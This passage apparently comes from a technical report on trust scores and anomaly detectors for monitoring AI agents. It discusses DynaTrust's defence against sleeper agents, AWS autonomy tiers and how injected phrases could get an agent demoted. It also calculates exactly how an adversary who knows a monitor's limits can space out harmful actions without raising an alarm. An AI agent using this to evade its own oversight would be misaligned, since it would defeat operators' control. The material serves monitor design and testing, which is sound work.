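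| Average so far | Newest score | Weight of the newest score |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 0.99 |
| Good | Bad | 0.999 |
| Bad | Good | 0.001 |
| Bad | Bad | 0.001 |

If the average is 0.8 and the next score is −0.5, the average drops to −0.499. It then takes about 485 time slots of good scores (0.8) to rise above zero.

Salimitari and colleagues simulated 100 devices over 500 time slots, with attacks in slots 101–150 and 251–300. An average of all scores since the start reacted too slowly to show the first attack. An EWMA reacted quickly but also recovered quickly once each attack stopped. The asymmetric average fell quickly and was still low at the end, after 200 slots without an attack, because with the weight of 0.001, 200 good slots close only 18% of the gap.

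This is effective against on-off behaviour but does a lot of harm if the first bad score was a mistake. The fourth weight also means that once the average is bad, further misconduct barely lowers it. If the first bad score is only −0.01 and 50 scores of −0.9 follow, the average falls to −0.05 and needs 64 good slots to recover. A single score of −0.5 leads to a far longer exclusion than those 51 bad slots. A larger weight in the last row would fix this.

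#### Comparing rewards and penalties

*Trust-Awareness to Secure Swarm Intelligence from Data Injection Attack* (Han, Krummacker and colleagues, 2022) compares several combinations of rewards and penalties. In the simulation, 100 mobile agents share distance measurements to find a target, and between 3 and 10 of them sometimes report false distances. A detector misses half of the false reports and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.5, and the system treats it as an attacker if its score is below 0.382.

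A linear reward adds 0.05 to the score and a linear penalty subtracts 0.05. An exponential reward doubles the score and an exponential penalty halves it. The baseline had no memory and labelled an agent an attacker whenever the detector flagged its latest report.

Before long, all four combinations with memory wrongly accused fewer honest agents than the baseline did. But when attackers lied in half of the rounds, only the combination of linear rewards and exponential penalties clearly missed fewer attackers than the baseline. When attackers lied in 10% of rounds, no combination did better than the baseline, and all missed more than 85% of attackers.

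When the detector flags about 21% of an agent's reports, the average gain from unflagged rounds balances the average loss from halving at a score of 0.382. The detector flags 27.5% of reports from an attacker that lies half the time, so that attacker's score tends to fall below the cutoff. It flags only 9.5% of reports from an attacker that lies in 10% of rounds, compared with 5% for an honest agent, so this attacker's score usually stays high. The update rule can't make up for a detector that barely distinguishes this attacker from an honest agent, but a CUSUM on the flags could still tell them apart over a longer period.

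#### DynaTrust

*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies asymmetric trust to groups of AI agents that write code together. The goal is to stop sleeper agents, which behave normally until a trigger activates them. A small language model screens every instruction that one agent sends to another and passes doubtful ones to a jury of other agents. Each juror's vote counts in proportion to its own trust and stated confidence. The verdict updates the sender's Beta score, with bad evidence multiplied by a penalty factor Ψ much larger than 1. The system isolates an agent when its score falls below 0.3.

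The heavier weight on bad evidence works as it does in SuperLocalMemory. For an agent with a long good record, this weight divides the number of bad actions needed to reach the cutoff by roughly Ψ. With Ψ = 10, the 238 bad actions calculated earlier for an agent with 100 good ones would drop to 24. But the formula has no forgetting factor, so a longer record still lengthens the delay. Li and colleagues don't give the value of Ψ they used, so readers can't calculate the delay in their system.

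The experiments mixed ordinary coding tasks with attacks at a ratio of five to one. The table shows averages over four agent frameworks and five language models.

| Defence | Attacks stopped | Ordinary tasks completed | Ordinary tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Isolation after one failed check | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

Isolating agents at the first failure stopped only 2.4 percentage points more attacks and reduced completed work by 18 points. When Li and colleagues removed the trust history from DynaTrust but kept the screening and the jury, the share of attacks stopped fell by about 5 to 21 points, and the system wrongly flagged more ordinary tasks. Accumulated evidence therefore improved both security and usefulness in these tests.

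This tolerance can delay the isolation of a malicious agent. In a case study of 100 turns, one such agent mixed attacks with ordinary work, and its trust dropped at each attack and then partly recovered. The system isolated it only at turn 69, when its score reached 0.226. The jury could block individual instructions before then, so the delay didn't mean that every attack succeeded. A system without such a check on each action would depend much more on the score.

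After isolating an agent, DynaTrust starts a copy with the same role, an empty memory and a clean trust record. In the case study, the copy's trust score reached about 0.95 within three turns. A clean record makes sense if the attack was stored in the old agent's memory. But if the problem lies in the underlying model or the role description, the copy has the same problem and is trusted again. Dellarocas, by contrast, recommends starting every newcomer with the worst possible reputation where participants can easily get a new identity.

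### Promotion gaps and safety floors

Amazon's graduated autonomy system follows that advice. AWS starts every new agent in the lowest of four tiers, regardless of its test results. Each agent gets a composite score from 0 to 100 based on its last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score, safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each, and efficiency for 15%.

| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
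|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–40 | Read and list |
| 2 | 41–70 | Also write, with human approval for high-risk operations |
| 3 | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| 4 | 91–100 | Everything, with an audit afterwards |

Promotion is slow because the score must stay at least 5 points above the bottom of the new tier for the whole 50-action window. An agent therefore needs 76 to enter tier 3 and 96 to enter tier 4. It keeps its tier until the score falls to the tier's lower boundary. The noise in the running example is 5 points per action on this scale, so a 50-action average has a standard deviation of only 0.7 points. A 5-point gap is then ample to keep noise from switching permissions on and off, although a change in task difficulty could still do so.

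The framework demotes the agent immediately if the safety score drops below a separate floor or the system detects an injection (malicious instructions hidden in the agent's input). It then redeploys the last version of the agent known to be stable.

The composite score could not trigger such a demotion by itself. If an agent with perfect scores takes one action that scores zero on safety, its safety average over 50 actions falls by 100/50 = 2 points. Safety makes up a fifth of the composite, so the composite falls by only 0.4 points. Even if all 50 actions scored zero on safety and were otherwise perfect, the composite would be 80 and the agent would qualify for tier 3.

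A separate floor prevents good scores in other areas from hiding poor safety. But AWS doesn't give the floor's value or say whether the safety score it applies to is also an average over 50 actions. If the floor were 70 and applied to the average, a previously perfect agent could take 15 actions that score zero on safety and still average exactly 70, so only the sixteenth would trigger the demotion. If the floor applied to each action, the first would trigger it. Anyone copying the design should decide which to use, and probably use both, with a low floor for single actions and a higher one for the average.

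The share of the agent's proposed actions that operators reject also caps its safety score. If they reject 30%, the score cannot exceed 70. This helps when operators notice something that the automatic scoring misses.

*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar floor when evaluating records of completed agent tasks. Its composite trust score combines ten measures, and security has a weight of only 8%, so an agent that scored zero on security could still score 92 out of 100. To prevent this, *AgentAudit* caps the composite at 30 if the score for security, execution integrity or faithfulness to tool outputs is 29.9 or lower.

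Such a cap lets a tiny change in the security score cause a large drop in the composite. If everything else is perfect, a security score of 30 gives a composite of 94.4, while 29.9 gives 30. A language-model judge's scores can easily vary by more than a tenth of a point, so a live monitor with this rule would again be sensitive to single misjudgements, which smoothing was meant to prevent. A second independent judgement for scores near the floor would reduce the problem.

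### What fast demotion costs

#### Honest mistakes

An asymmetric rule can penalize an unlucky agent more than a careful attacker. Suppose an honest agent's actions score 0.90, except that every twentieth scores 0 because of a broken tool or a judging error. With the symmetric EWMA in the first table, the agent's published score never falls below 0.80. With the asymmetric one, it repeatedly falls to 0.67, and the agent loses its permissions. An attacker that limits itself to one harmful action in 14, each scoring 0.30, keeps its permissions under the same asymmetric rule.

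The same problem appears in the economic model. *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard*, the published version of Dellarocas's 2003 work, relates the remaining loss of efficiency to the chance that honest sellers get "unfair" bad ratings. Better raw scores can remove that loss, but punishing bad ratings more heavily can't, because the site has to punish bad luck along with cheating.

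#### False reports

When other participants supply the ratings and demotion is fast, a few false complaints can sharply lower a competitor's trust score, and slow recovery keeps it low. Suzuki, Tyou and colleagues (2023) include such "rating attacks" in a simulation of EigenTrust in an online marketplace with 100 users, 10 of them attackers.

The attackers behaved normally for 50 transactions. If they then cheated at every opportunity, their trust scores eventually fell. If they sold proper goods half of the time, or had accomplices who did, their scores rose sharply and stayed high. If they also mixed honest ratings with false ones, their scores repeatedly rose and fell. Suzuki and colleagues suggest treating such oscillation as a warning sign. An operator could apply this to on-off behaviour by counting how often an agent's score falls and recovers, but this would also flag agents that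 alternate between easy and hard tasks.

To counter false reports, TrustGuard accepts a rating only with a signed proof that the two parties agreed to a transaction, which stops anyone from inventing transactions with a victim. It also weights each rating by how closely the rater's past ratings agree with those of the node doing the calculation. It measures this agreement as 1 minus the root-mean-square difference between their ratings of partners they have in common.

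For example, a rater whose ratings typically differ by 0.1 has a similarity of 0.9, and one whose ratings differ by 0.8 has a similarity of 0.2. If five raters of the first kind give a participant 1 and five of the second kind give it 0, the participant's weighted score is 0.82 instead of 0.50. In the simulations, this method remained effective when many nodes were malicious and colluding. Weighting ratings by the rater's own trust score, as other systems do, was very sensitive to even a few colluding nodes.

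The similarity weighting protects less against a rater that lies about only one victim. If a rater agrees perfectly about 24 shared partners and gives the opposite rating to a 25th, its similarity is still 0.8.

#### Demotion as denial of service

If an event automatically lowers an agent's trust, an outsider who can cause that event may be able to disable the agent without submitting a rating. AWS checks every proposed tool call for known injection phrases, and one match blocks the call and lowers the agent's trust. The author of a document could trigger this penalty by including such a phrase, if the agent quoted it in a tool call while summarising the document. AgentCap counts refused requests as anomalies, so an outsider could similarly get an agent isolated by tricking it into making a few forbidden requests.

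The damage can spread when agents delegate work to one another. In the AWS design, a delegated action gets the lowest tier of any agent in the chain. This stops a restricted agent from acting through a more trusted one, but demoting one widely used agent also restricts every chain that includes it.

A designer can reduce this risk by having the system block a suspicious call at once, whoever caused it, but lower the agent's trust only if the agent tried to act on the malicious instruction.

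### Graded restrictions, review and fixed budgets

Fast demotion does less damage when it removes only the permissions that could cause serious harm. An agent that drops from tier 3 to tier 2 in the AWS design can still read and write, but it needs human approval for high-risk operations. A false alarm then slows the agent down instead of stopping it, so an operator can set a more sensitive trigger.

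Where trust affects how much an agent's data count, the restriction can be continuous. Han and colleagues propose two ways to use reports from agents that are above the cutoff but not fully trusted. One divides the agent's reported distance from the target by its trust score, so a report of 10 metres counts as 20 metres if the score is 0.5. The other selects reports at random, with a probability proportional to trust. The first method fails against an agent that reports a distance of zero, because zero divided by any score is zero.

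Some permissions should not depend on a trust score. AWS separately recommends making high-risk operations ineligible for standing approval, or requiring people to reconfirm approval at fixed intervals. Good conduct then doesn't earn access to those operations, so an attacker can't gain it through on-off behaviour.

Human review suits evidence that is too weak for automatic demotion. tianpan.co (2026) recommends sending gradual warning signs to a review queue for assessment within 24 hours. These signs include a slow rise in how often people override the agent and a cluster of similar errors that are each too small to trigger a response. An agent that acts once a minute takes 1,440 actions in 24 hours, so this delay is acceptable only if the possible harm per action is small. For more serious signs, the system should suspend the dangerous permissions first and let the reviewer restore them.

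In TrustGuard's simulations, delay weakened the penalty for misbehaving. A trusted third party settles disputes about transaction proofs, and while it is offline a node can cheat without affecting its score. The penalty fell by 10% when the third party was offline for 5% of the memory length, and by 34% when it was offline for 30%.

None of these measures removes the basic weakness of a score that recovers, which is that an agent can keep doing harm if it spaces its violations out. With the asymmetric EWMA above, an agent can take one harmful action in every 14 indefinitely and still keep its permissions, so the total number of harmful actions has no limit. A lifetime cap on violations would limit the total. For example, the operator could allow an agent ten violations over its lifetime and then revoke its permissions, however well it behaved in between.

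Such a budget also counts the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly reports a violation in one healthy action out of 1,000, an honest agent that acts once a minute will use up a budget of ten in about a week. Anyone able to frame the agent could also do it permanent damage. The budget should therefore count only violations that a person has confirmed, and a person should be able to correct an entry later. Ordinary errors can stay in the recoverable score.

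The budget also has to carry over when an agent is restarted or replaced. If a replacement with the same model, credentials and owner gets a new budget, an attacker can reset the budget by getting the old agent isolated. Attaching the budget to the credentials or the owner prevents this, but an operator who has repaired the agent will then need a documented way to grant it a new budget.

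## Testing the monitor against an adversary who knows its settings

Replaying recorded attacks shows how well a monitor detects those attacks, but it is a poor guide to how the monitor would perform against someone who knows its alarm limits, because that person can choose behaviour that stays within them. In 2002, David Wagner and Paolo Soto showed that attackers can evade intrusion detection by making an attack look like a program's normal behaviour.

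Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, show that testing a monitor only on a fixed set of attacks can be misleading. They used a room-sized experimental water treatment plant, in which one stage adds acid to keep the water's pH near 7. Their monitor predicted each pH reading with a simple linear model and ran a CUSUM on the residuals, the differences between the readings and the predictions. It detected a falsified sensor, a sabotaged pump and several random attacks, so a standard evaluation would have given it a detection rate of 100%. They then calculated attacks that would stay below the CUSUM's alarm limit. Even when the monitor used a more detailed linear model, such an attack could bring the pH below 5 in less than three minutes, low enough to damage the plant's filters.

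The detection rate against this kind of adversary is 0% at every alarm limit, so it can't be used to compare detectors. A tighter limit still helps because the adversary has to do less harm to stay below it. *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* (2016), a companion survey by the same team, points out that the field inherited its methods from fault detection, which engineers designed for equipment failures and accidents.

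### Undetected impact against false alarms

Urbina and colleagues replace the detection rate with the undetected impact, the most harm per unit of time that an adversary can do without raising an alarm. They plot it against the expected time between false alarms. Each detector's curve is made up of one point for each alarm limit, and the detector with the lower curve is better.

An auditor can compute the false-alarm axis from healthy data:

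1. Collect healthy raw scores that nobody used to tune the detector.
2. Run the detector on them once for each alarm limit, restarting it after every alarm.
3. Divide the number of healthy actions by the number of alarms.

The impact axis is a calculation about the worst case:

1. Choose the harm to measure, such as the total shortfall in the raw scores or the number of customer records exposed.
2. Assume that the adversary knows the baseline, the test, its limits and its current state.
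3. For each alarm limit, find the greatest harm possible over a fixed period with the detector's statistic never above the limit.
4. Divide by the length of the period.

Urbina and colleagues consider data from working systems best for measuring false alarms, since simulated noise gives unrealistic results. For testing attacks, they consider simulation best because nobody can safely attack a working plant.

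Noise that isn't normally distributed can make false alarms much more frequent than planned. *Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks* (Renganathan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2019) therefore sets limits that hold for every noise distribution with given moments, such as its mean and variance, but wider limits let a hidden attacker do more. For a test on single trust scores, this guarantee would make the limit too wide to use. Keeping false alarms to one per 741 actions, whatever the distribution, would need a limit 27 standard deviations below the mean. In the running example that is a shortfall of 1.36, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1.

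### Results from the water plant

In another stage of the plant, the attacker falsifies the water level in a tank. The controller closes the inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 m, and the tank overflows at 1.1 m, so a hidden deviation of 0.3 m is enough for a spill. Urbina and colleagues ran 20 undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes. The memoryless test prevented a spill only when its limits were so tight that it raised many false alarms. A CUSUM prevented a spill while raising a false alarm about every 170 minutes.

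That last figure is imprecise because it comes from eight hours of attack-free operation, with about three false alarms. The true interval could plausibly be anywhere from one hour to thirteen. The CUSUM's advantage over the memoryless test is better supported, because it also appeared in traffic from a working water utility and in a simulated power grid.

The pH stage was harder to protect. The attacker needed more than five minutes to bring the pH below 5 with the best of three models in place, and less than three minutes with either of the other two. None of the models could prevent this given enough time. The comparison covered only settings that produced a false alarm at least once every two minutes.

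At the water utility, Urbina and colleagues also tried predicting a signal using a second one that closely tracked it. This reduced the impact an attacker could have without being detected, provided the attacker controlled only one of the two signals. A trust monitor could do something similar by checking the judge's score against a log of tool calls that the agent can't edit.

### What each detector tolerates

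Let dₜ again be the shortfall of action t from the healthy mean. A Shewhart test has no memory, so it permits dₜ to be as high as Lσ on every action, and the total shortfall over N actions can reach LσN.

A CUSUM total is never smaller than the sum of what has gone into it:

S_N ≥ (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N) − kN

If there has been no alarm, S_N is at most h, so

d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N ≤ h + kN

The average shortfall is therefore at most k + h/N, whatever pattern the adversary chooses. The alarm limit h adds a one-off amount, so its effect on the average shrinks as the attack goes on, leaving only the allowance k. In the running example, the adversary can sustain a shortfall of 0.15 without triggering the Shewhart test, but only 0.025 without triggering the CUSUM test.

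The same reasoning gives a bound for the other detectors. The table assumes that each detector starts from a neutral state and has a fixed baseline. Each averages at least 700 healthy actions between false alarms.

| Test | Shortfall tolerated indefinitely | Largest single shortfall | Most in 100 actions | Most in 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart, limit 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 15 | 150 |
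| EWMA, λ = 0.1, limit 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.34 | 3.8 | 35 |
| Mean of last 50, limit 0.021 | 0.021 | any | 2.1 | 21 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.025, h = 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.275 | 2.8 | 25 |
| GLR, c = 3.675 | none | 0.18 | 1.8 | 5.8 |

The 50-action mean has a low long-run limit, but one action in every 50 can score 0 without triggering an alarm. This is another reason to run a Shewhart test alongside a detector with memory.

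The GLR test has the tightest bound over long periods because one of its sums always starts where the attack starts. That sum can't exceed cσ√N without raising an alarm, so the average shortfall an attacker can sustain shrinks towards zero. But if the designer restricts the test to the last M actions, the attacker can sustain a shortfall of cσ/√M indefinitely, or 0.006 for M = 1,000. Without that restriction, the test would eventually react to errors in the baseline. If the operator estimates the healthy mean from 1,000 scores and gets it one standard error too high, that error alone triggers an alarm after about 13,500 healthy actions.

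A smaller allowance makes a CUSUM stricter in the long run. Halving k to 0.0125 requires raising h to about 0.42 to keep the same false-alarm rate, so the bound changes from 0.25 + 0.025N to 0.42 + 0.0125N. The new bound is lower for any attack that lasts more than about 14 actions.

The CUSUM bound fails if the designer limits how much one action can add to the total. With the limit of 0.15 suggested earlier for misread actions, the adversary can make one action in seven as harmful as it likes without triggering the CUSUM. The Shewhart test still catches these actions, so this limit is safe only if someone investigates every Shewhart alarm.

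### Bounds for physical systems

*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) proved similar bounds for machines and plants with several sensors. Both detectors use z, the sum of the squared residuals after scaling for noise, which averages m for m sensors when nothing is wrong. The chi-squared detector, which has no memory, raises an alarm when z exceeds α. The CUSUM detector adds z − b to a running total at every step, and b has to be larger than m or the total would grow even without an attack.

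An adversary can hold z at α under the first detector, but only at b in the long run under the second. The bound on how far this can push the system's estimate of its own state grows with the square root of z, so it is √(α/b) times larger under the first detector.

Murguia and Ruths conclude that, for two sensors and false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%, the chi-squared detector allows at least twice as much deviation as the CUSUM. But their formula for the ratio, √(α/b), gives values between 1.5 and 2.1 when α is between 4.60 and 9.21 and b is close to 2. The values stay above two only if the square root is left out. In their simulation of a chemical reactor, with b set to twice its minimum, the ratio was 1.28.

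The sixfold difference in the running example is larger because its CUSUM adds up signed shortfalls, so healthy variation above and below the mean cancels out. Squared residuals can't cancel, so b must be above 1 for a single sensor. The squared CUSUM therefore tolerates a lasting deviation of at least one standard deviation, or 0.05 on the trust scale, instead of 0.025.

These results depend on several assumptions:

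- The system is linear and its noise is normal with a known spread.
- A Kalman filter, the standard method for estimating the state of such a system, has settled before the attack.
- The adversary reads and controls every sensor and knows every setting, including the current CUSUM total.
- Errors in the estimate die out on their own once the attacker has cancelled the sensors' corrections. If they grow instead, an undetected attack can push the estimate arbitrarily far.

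Murguia and Ruths note that the CUSUM has an added advantage in practice, because an attacker would need the whole history of observations to reconstruct its total.

Tunga, Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks*, studied a detector that sums z over a moving window, which gives it more memory than a memoryless detector and less than the CUSUM. For three sensors and a 5% false-alarm rate, the tolerated z per observation is 7.81 without memory, 5.26 with a window of 4, 3.59 with a window of 50 and 3 for the CUSUM. A window of moderate length therefore provides most of the benefit of memory.

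Umsonst and Sandberg (2021), in *Experimental evaluation of sensor attacks and defense mechanisms in feedback systems*, tested the theory on physical equipment. The worst impact they achieved was close to the theoretical worst case, and it was smaller when the detector had memory. When the controller accumulated past errors, the attacker had to know the controller's state perfectly to stay hidden.

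*Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on squared residuals. It shows that when a monitor samples very rapidly, the chi-squared detector effectively measures only the size of the noise, which a slow push in one direction doesn't change. A likelihood-ratio test still responds to the push.

A CUSUM can also perform poorly when an attacker cancels an attack's visible effects. In water treatment simulations, *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) found that a detector of unusual patterns over time consistently outperformed a CUSUM on residuals. The bounds above limit how far the residuals can move, so they don't limit harm that leaves the residuals unchanged.

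### Adversaries who cannot remove the noise

The analysis so far has assumed that the adversary can set every score exactly. A compromised agent usually can't, because it doesn't control the judge's random errors. Urbina and colleagues describe a similar difference between falsifying a sensor, where the attacker chooses the reading, and manipulating a pump or generator, where the reading also depends on things the attacker can't predict.

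Noise makes a large difference close to the limits. In the running example, as calculated earlier, scores of exactly 0.88 never set off the CUSUM, but noisy scores that average 0.88 set it off after about 60 actions.

*Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) works out the best strategy for an adversary who can't remove the noise but knows A, the average time between false alarms. For a change of fixed size, the CUSUM's detection delay grows only with the logarithm of A. But if the adversary shrinks the change in proportion to 1/√A, the delay becomes a fixed fraction of A, and the detector is of little use. The total damage, the size of the change times the delay, is greatest for changes of about this size and grows with √A. Their follow-up, *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*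 (2026), extends the analysis to separate observations with normal or exponential distributions.

This keeps the damage before an alarm finite, whereas the earlier bounds grow for as long as the attack lasts. However, Ramtin and colleagues assume that the CUSUM is tuned to the exact change the adversary picks, and the outcome is worse with a fixed k. The next table gives the constant shortfall that does the most total damage before the alarm in the running example, calculated with Siegmund's formula.

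| k | h | Healthy actions per false alarm | Most damaging shortfall | Delay in actions | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.25 | 940 | 0.0065 | 330 | 2.1 |
| 0.025 | 0.40 | 19,000 | 0.0038 | 6,700 | 25 |
| 0.0125 | 0.72 | 19,000 | 0.0023 | 6,900 | 16 |

In the earlier example, raising h from 0.25 to 0.40 delayed the alarm for a fall of 0.05 by only six actions. Against an adversary who chooses the size of the fall, the same change multiplies the possible damage by about twelve. An operator who needs false alarms to be as rare as they are at h = 0.40 can reverse part of that increase with a smaller k.

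### Adversaries who keep the alarm rate normal

If an attack never raises an alarm, a careful operator might notice that the usual false alarms have stopped. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) therefore considers a "hidden" attack, which raises alarms exactly as often as a healthy system would. For the chi-squared detector, the impact of this attack has no upper bound, because the observations that exceed the limit can exceed it by any amount.

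Trust scores have a floor, so a single action can't fall short by more than 0.90, but the harm it does may still be unlimited, for example if it deletes a database. In practice, operators can defend against a hidden attack by investigating each alarm and recording how far the score exceeded the limit, since the attack only works on an operator who watches the alarm rate alone.

The absence of alarms is a useful signal only if the detector is sensitive enough to raise false alarms often. If it raises one every 931 healthy actions on average, a healthy agent that acts once a minute has only a 1% chance of going three days without an alarm. If it raises one every 19,000 actions, it takes about two months without an alarm to reach the same level of evidence. A monitor could run a second, more sensitive CUSUM and check only that it still raises alarms, without anyone investigating them.

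Scores held just inside a limit also tend to be too regular. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) adds tests of whether residuals are balanced around zero and arrive in random order. In simulations of a ground vehicle, these tests exposed two attacks that kept the alarm rates of a threshold test and a CUSUM test normal. For a trust score, a simple first check would be to compare the standard deviation of the last 50 scores with its healthy value. In the running example, a standard deviation below 0.035 would be about three standard errors below the healthy value.

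Another defence is to make the limits unpredictable. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) proposes switching between alarm thresholds, taking into account false alarms, the impact of undetected attacks and the overhead of switching. An auditor should still calculate the impact for the loosest threshold, because the adversary may guess when it applies.

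### What carries over to trust scores

The Shewhart and CUSUM inequalities are arithmetic, so they hold for trust scores as well as water levels, but the reasoning that connects these inequalities to harm is weaker.

An engineer can use physics to predict a water level from the flow in and out, so any deviation needs an explanation. No such law predicts an agent's score on its next task, and harder work can lower its scores just as misconduct can. A separate baseline for each type of task would still improve prediction. If differences between types account for half of the variance in the running example, separate baselines reduce the standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.035, and all the limits can shrink by the same factor.

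Good scores can also offset bad ones. In the running example, a perfect action subtracts 0.125 from the CUSUM total, five times as much as an ordinary one. The bound applies to the net shortfall, so an agent can do more harm if it performs unusually well between harmful actions. Capping scores at the healthy mean prevents this, but h then has to be larger because a healthy agent's high scores no longer offset its low ones.

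The most important difference is that harm need not be proportional to the shortfall. Suppose one kind of action leaks one customer record and scores 0.80, while another leaks ten and scores 0.70. The calculation below ignores noise and assumes all other actions score 0.90.

| Detector | Worst undetected behaviour | Records leaked per action |
|---|---|---|
| Shewhart, limit 0.15 | every action scores 0.80 | 1 |
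| CUSUM, k = 0.025, h = 0.25 | one action in eight scores 0.70 | 1.25 |
| Both | one action in four scores 0.80 | 0.25 |

The CUSUM is six times as strict as the Shewhart test when measured by shortfall, but slightly worse when measured by leaked records. Using both tests together is four times as good as using the Shewhart test alone, again measured by leaked records. An auditor should therefore list the harmful actions that the agent's permissions allow, have the judge score examples of each, and calculate the impact axis in units of harm.

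This list will also reveal harmful actions that the judge scores as normal. No detector that reads only the score can limit these actions, so they need a separate check or a permission that doesn't depend on trust. Urbina and colleagues describe the same limit for industrial plants, where an attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can report perfect readings whatever the real system does.

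### A test plan

The tests below subtract known shortfalls from healthy scores and pass the result through the whole system, from raw score to permission. The first run uses a constant score of 0.90 to check whether the detectors match the calculations. The table gives the correct results for the Shewhart test with a limit of 0.15 and the CUSUM with k = 0.025 and h = 0.25.

| Pattern | Shortfall | Shewhart alarm | CUSUM alarm |
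|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 0.60 | action 1 | action 1 |
| Step | 0.14 | never | action 3 |
| Step | 0.03 | never | action 51 |
| Ramp | grows by 0.03 per action | action 6 | action 5 |
| Ramp | grows by 0.0003 per action | action 501 | action 124 |
| On-off | 0.20, one action in seven | action 1 | action 29 |
| On-off | 0.20, one action in eight | action 1 | never |
| Just under the Shewhart limit | 0.149 | never | action 3 |
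| Just under the CUSUM allowance | 0.024 | never | never |

If the monitor also has a self-updating baseline with λ = 0.02 and a band of 0.15, the test plan should include a ramp of 0.0029 per action, which is just under the fastest drift that this baseline fails to detect. The CUSUM, which uses a fixed baseline, should detect the ramp on action 22.

The second test replaces the constant with recorded healthy scores and uses at least 1,000 random starting points for each pattern. For every run, the tester records the delays until the alarm and until the agent loses its permissions, and the total harm in between. The slowest 5% of runs are worth examining separately, since an adversary may be able to choose a favourable moment.

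In the third run, a tester who has all the settings and the list of harmful actions looks for the most harmful pattern that raises no alarm. If that pattern does more harm than the calculated bound, either the calculation or the software is wrong. The operator should repeat all three runs after any change to the judge, the baseline, the damping or an alarm limit.

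## Running the monitor on deployed AI models and agents

The baseline for monitoring a live agent comes from that agent's own past behavior. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of data per agent, including how many reasoning steps it takes, which tools it chooses and how often it hands a task to a person. The team then refreshes the baseline from a rolling window, weekly for agents still under development and monthly or less often for stable ones. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* adds measures specific to the agent's job, such as outbound email for a support agent and executed commands for a coding agent.

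What a monitor scores can matter more than which detector it uses. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), an agent worked under repeated pressure to contact people outside an authorised group. It made at least one search that dropped an authorised restriction in all fifteen runs, but contacted someone it shouldn't have in only two. Scoring searches as well as completed actions would raise the share of runs in which a monitor detects a problem from 13% to 100%.

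Scoring every action with a language model is expensive, so some teams score only a sample. In June, Microsoft (2026) released a preview feature that evaluates a selection of live agent records, prioritising the most informative ones. The average score of that selection isn't comparable with a baseline built from all actions, so a detector needs a separate random sample. If that sample includes one action in ten, a delay of 10 scored actions means a delay of about 100 agent actions.

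### Rolling baselines and fixed references

AWS recommends its CloudWatch service for the comparison. According to AWS's *Using CloudWatch anomaly detection*, the service learns a band of expected values from up to two weeks of data, allows for hourly, daily and weekly patterns, and retrains as the values change. It also models long upward and downward trends, so a steady decline can become part of what it expects. Because the built-in model uses at most two weeks of data, it can't provide the monthly baseline that AWS recommends for stable agents.

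The same documentation gives a formula for a custom band: the median of the last 60 minutes plus or minus three standard deviations over that hour. Suppose the agent in the running example acts once a minute and its raw scores fall by 0.015 per action, from 0.90 to 0.30 in 40 minutes. Apart from noise in the newest score, the scores stay inside the band because the median follows the decline and the decline increases the standard deviation, which widens the band.

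A code sample in Google Cloud's *Run monitoring jobs* compares each 24-hour window of data with a baseline from the 24 hours before it. The sample's comment describes a daily run at midnight, but the code schedules one every hour. Google's tool also accepts training data as a fixed baseline. The open-source tool Evidently AI always compares current data with a reference dataset that the user supplies. DataRobot charts how live data differs from the model's training data over time.

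A monitor can run both, using the rolling comparison for sudden shifts and the fixed one for slow drift.

### The population stability index

DataRobot's chart uses the population stability index (PSI), which banks developed to check whether today's loan applicants still resemble those on whom they built a credit model. The user sorts the scores into bands and calculates

PSI = sum over bands of (p − q) × ln(p/q)

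where q is the band's share of the reference data and p its share of the recent data. du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give the usual rule of thumb. A value below 0.1 means no substantial change, and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one.

In the running example, suppose the mean raw score has fallen from 0.90 to 0.88:

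| Raw score | Reference share | Recent share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.85 | 15.9% | 27.4% | 0.063 |
| 0.85–0.90 | 34.1% | 38.1% | 0.004 |
| 0.90–0.95 | 34.1% | 26.4% | 0.020 |
| above 0.95 | 15.9% | 8.1% | 0.053 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.140 |

Suppose the mean reached 0.88 by falling 0.005 a week for four weeks. Comparing each week with the one before gives a PSI of about 0.009 every time, which looks like no change. The PSI against the original reference is 0.14 after four weeks and 0.31 after six.

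The rule of thumb does not account for sample size, which du Pisanie and colleagues consider a serious weakness. With ten equal bands and 100 actions, a healthy agent's PSI exceeds 0.1 about a third of the time by chance. To keep false alarms to one in 100 checks, the limit should be about 0.22 with 100 actions and 0.002 with 10,000. An operator can find the limit by drawing many random samples of the planned size from the reference shares, calculating the PSI of each and taking a high percentile of the results.

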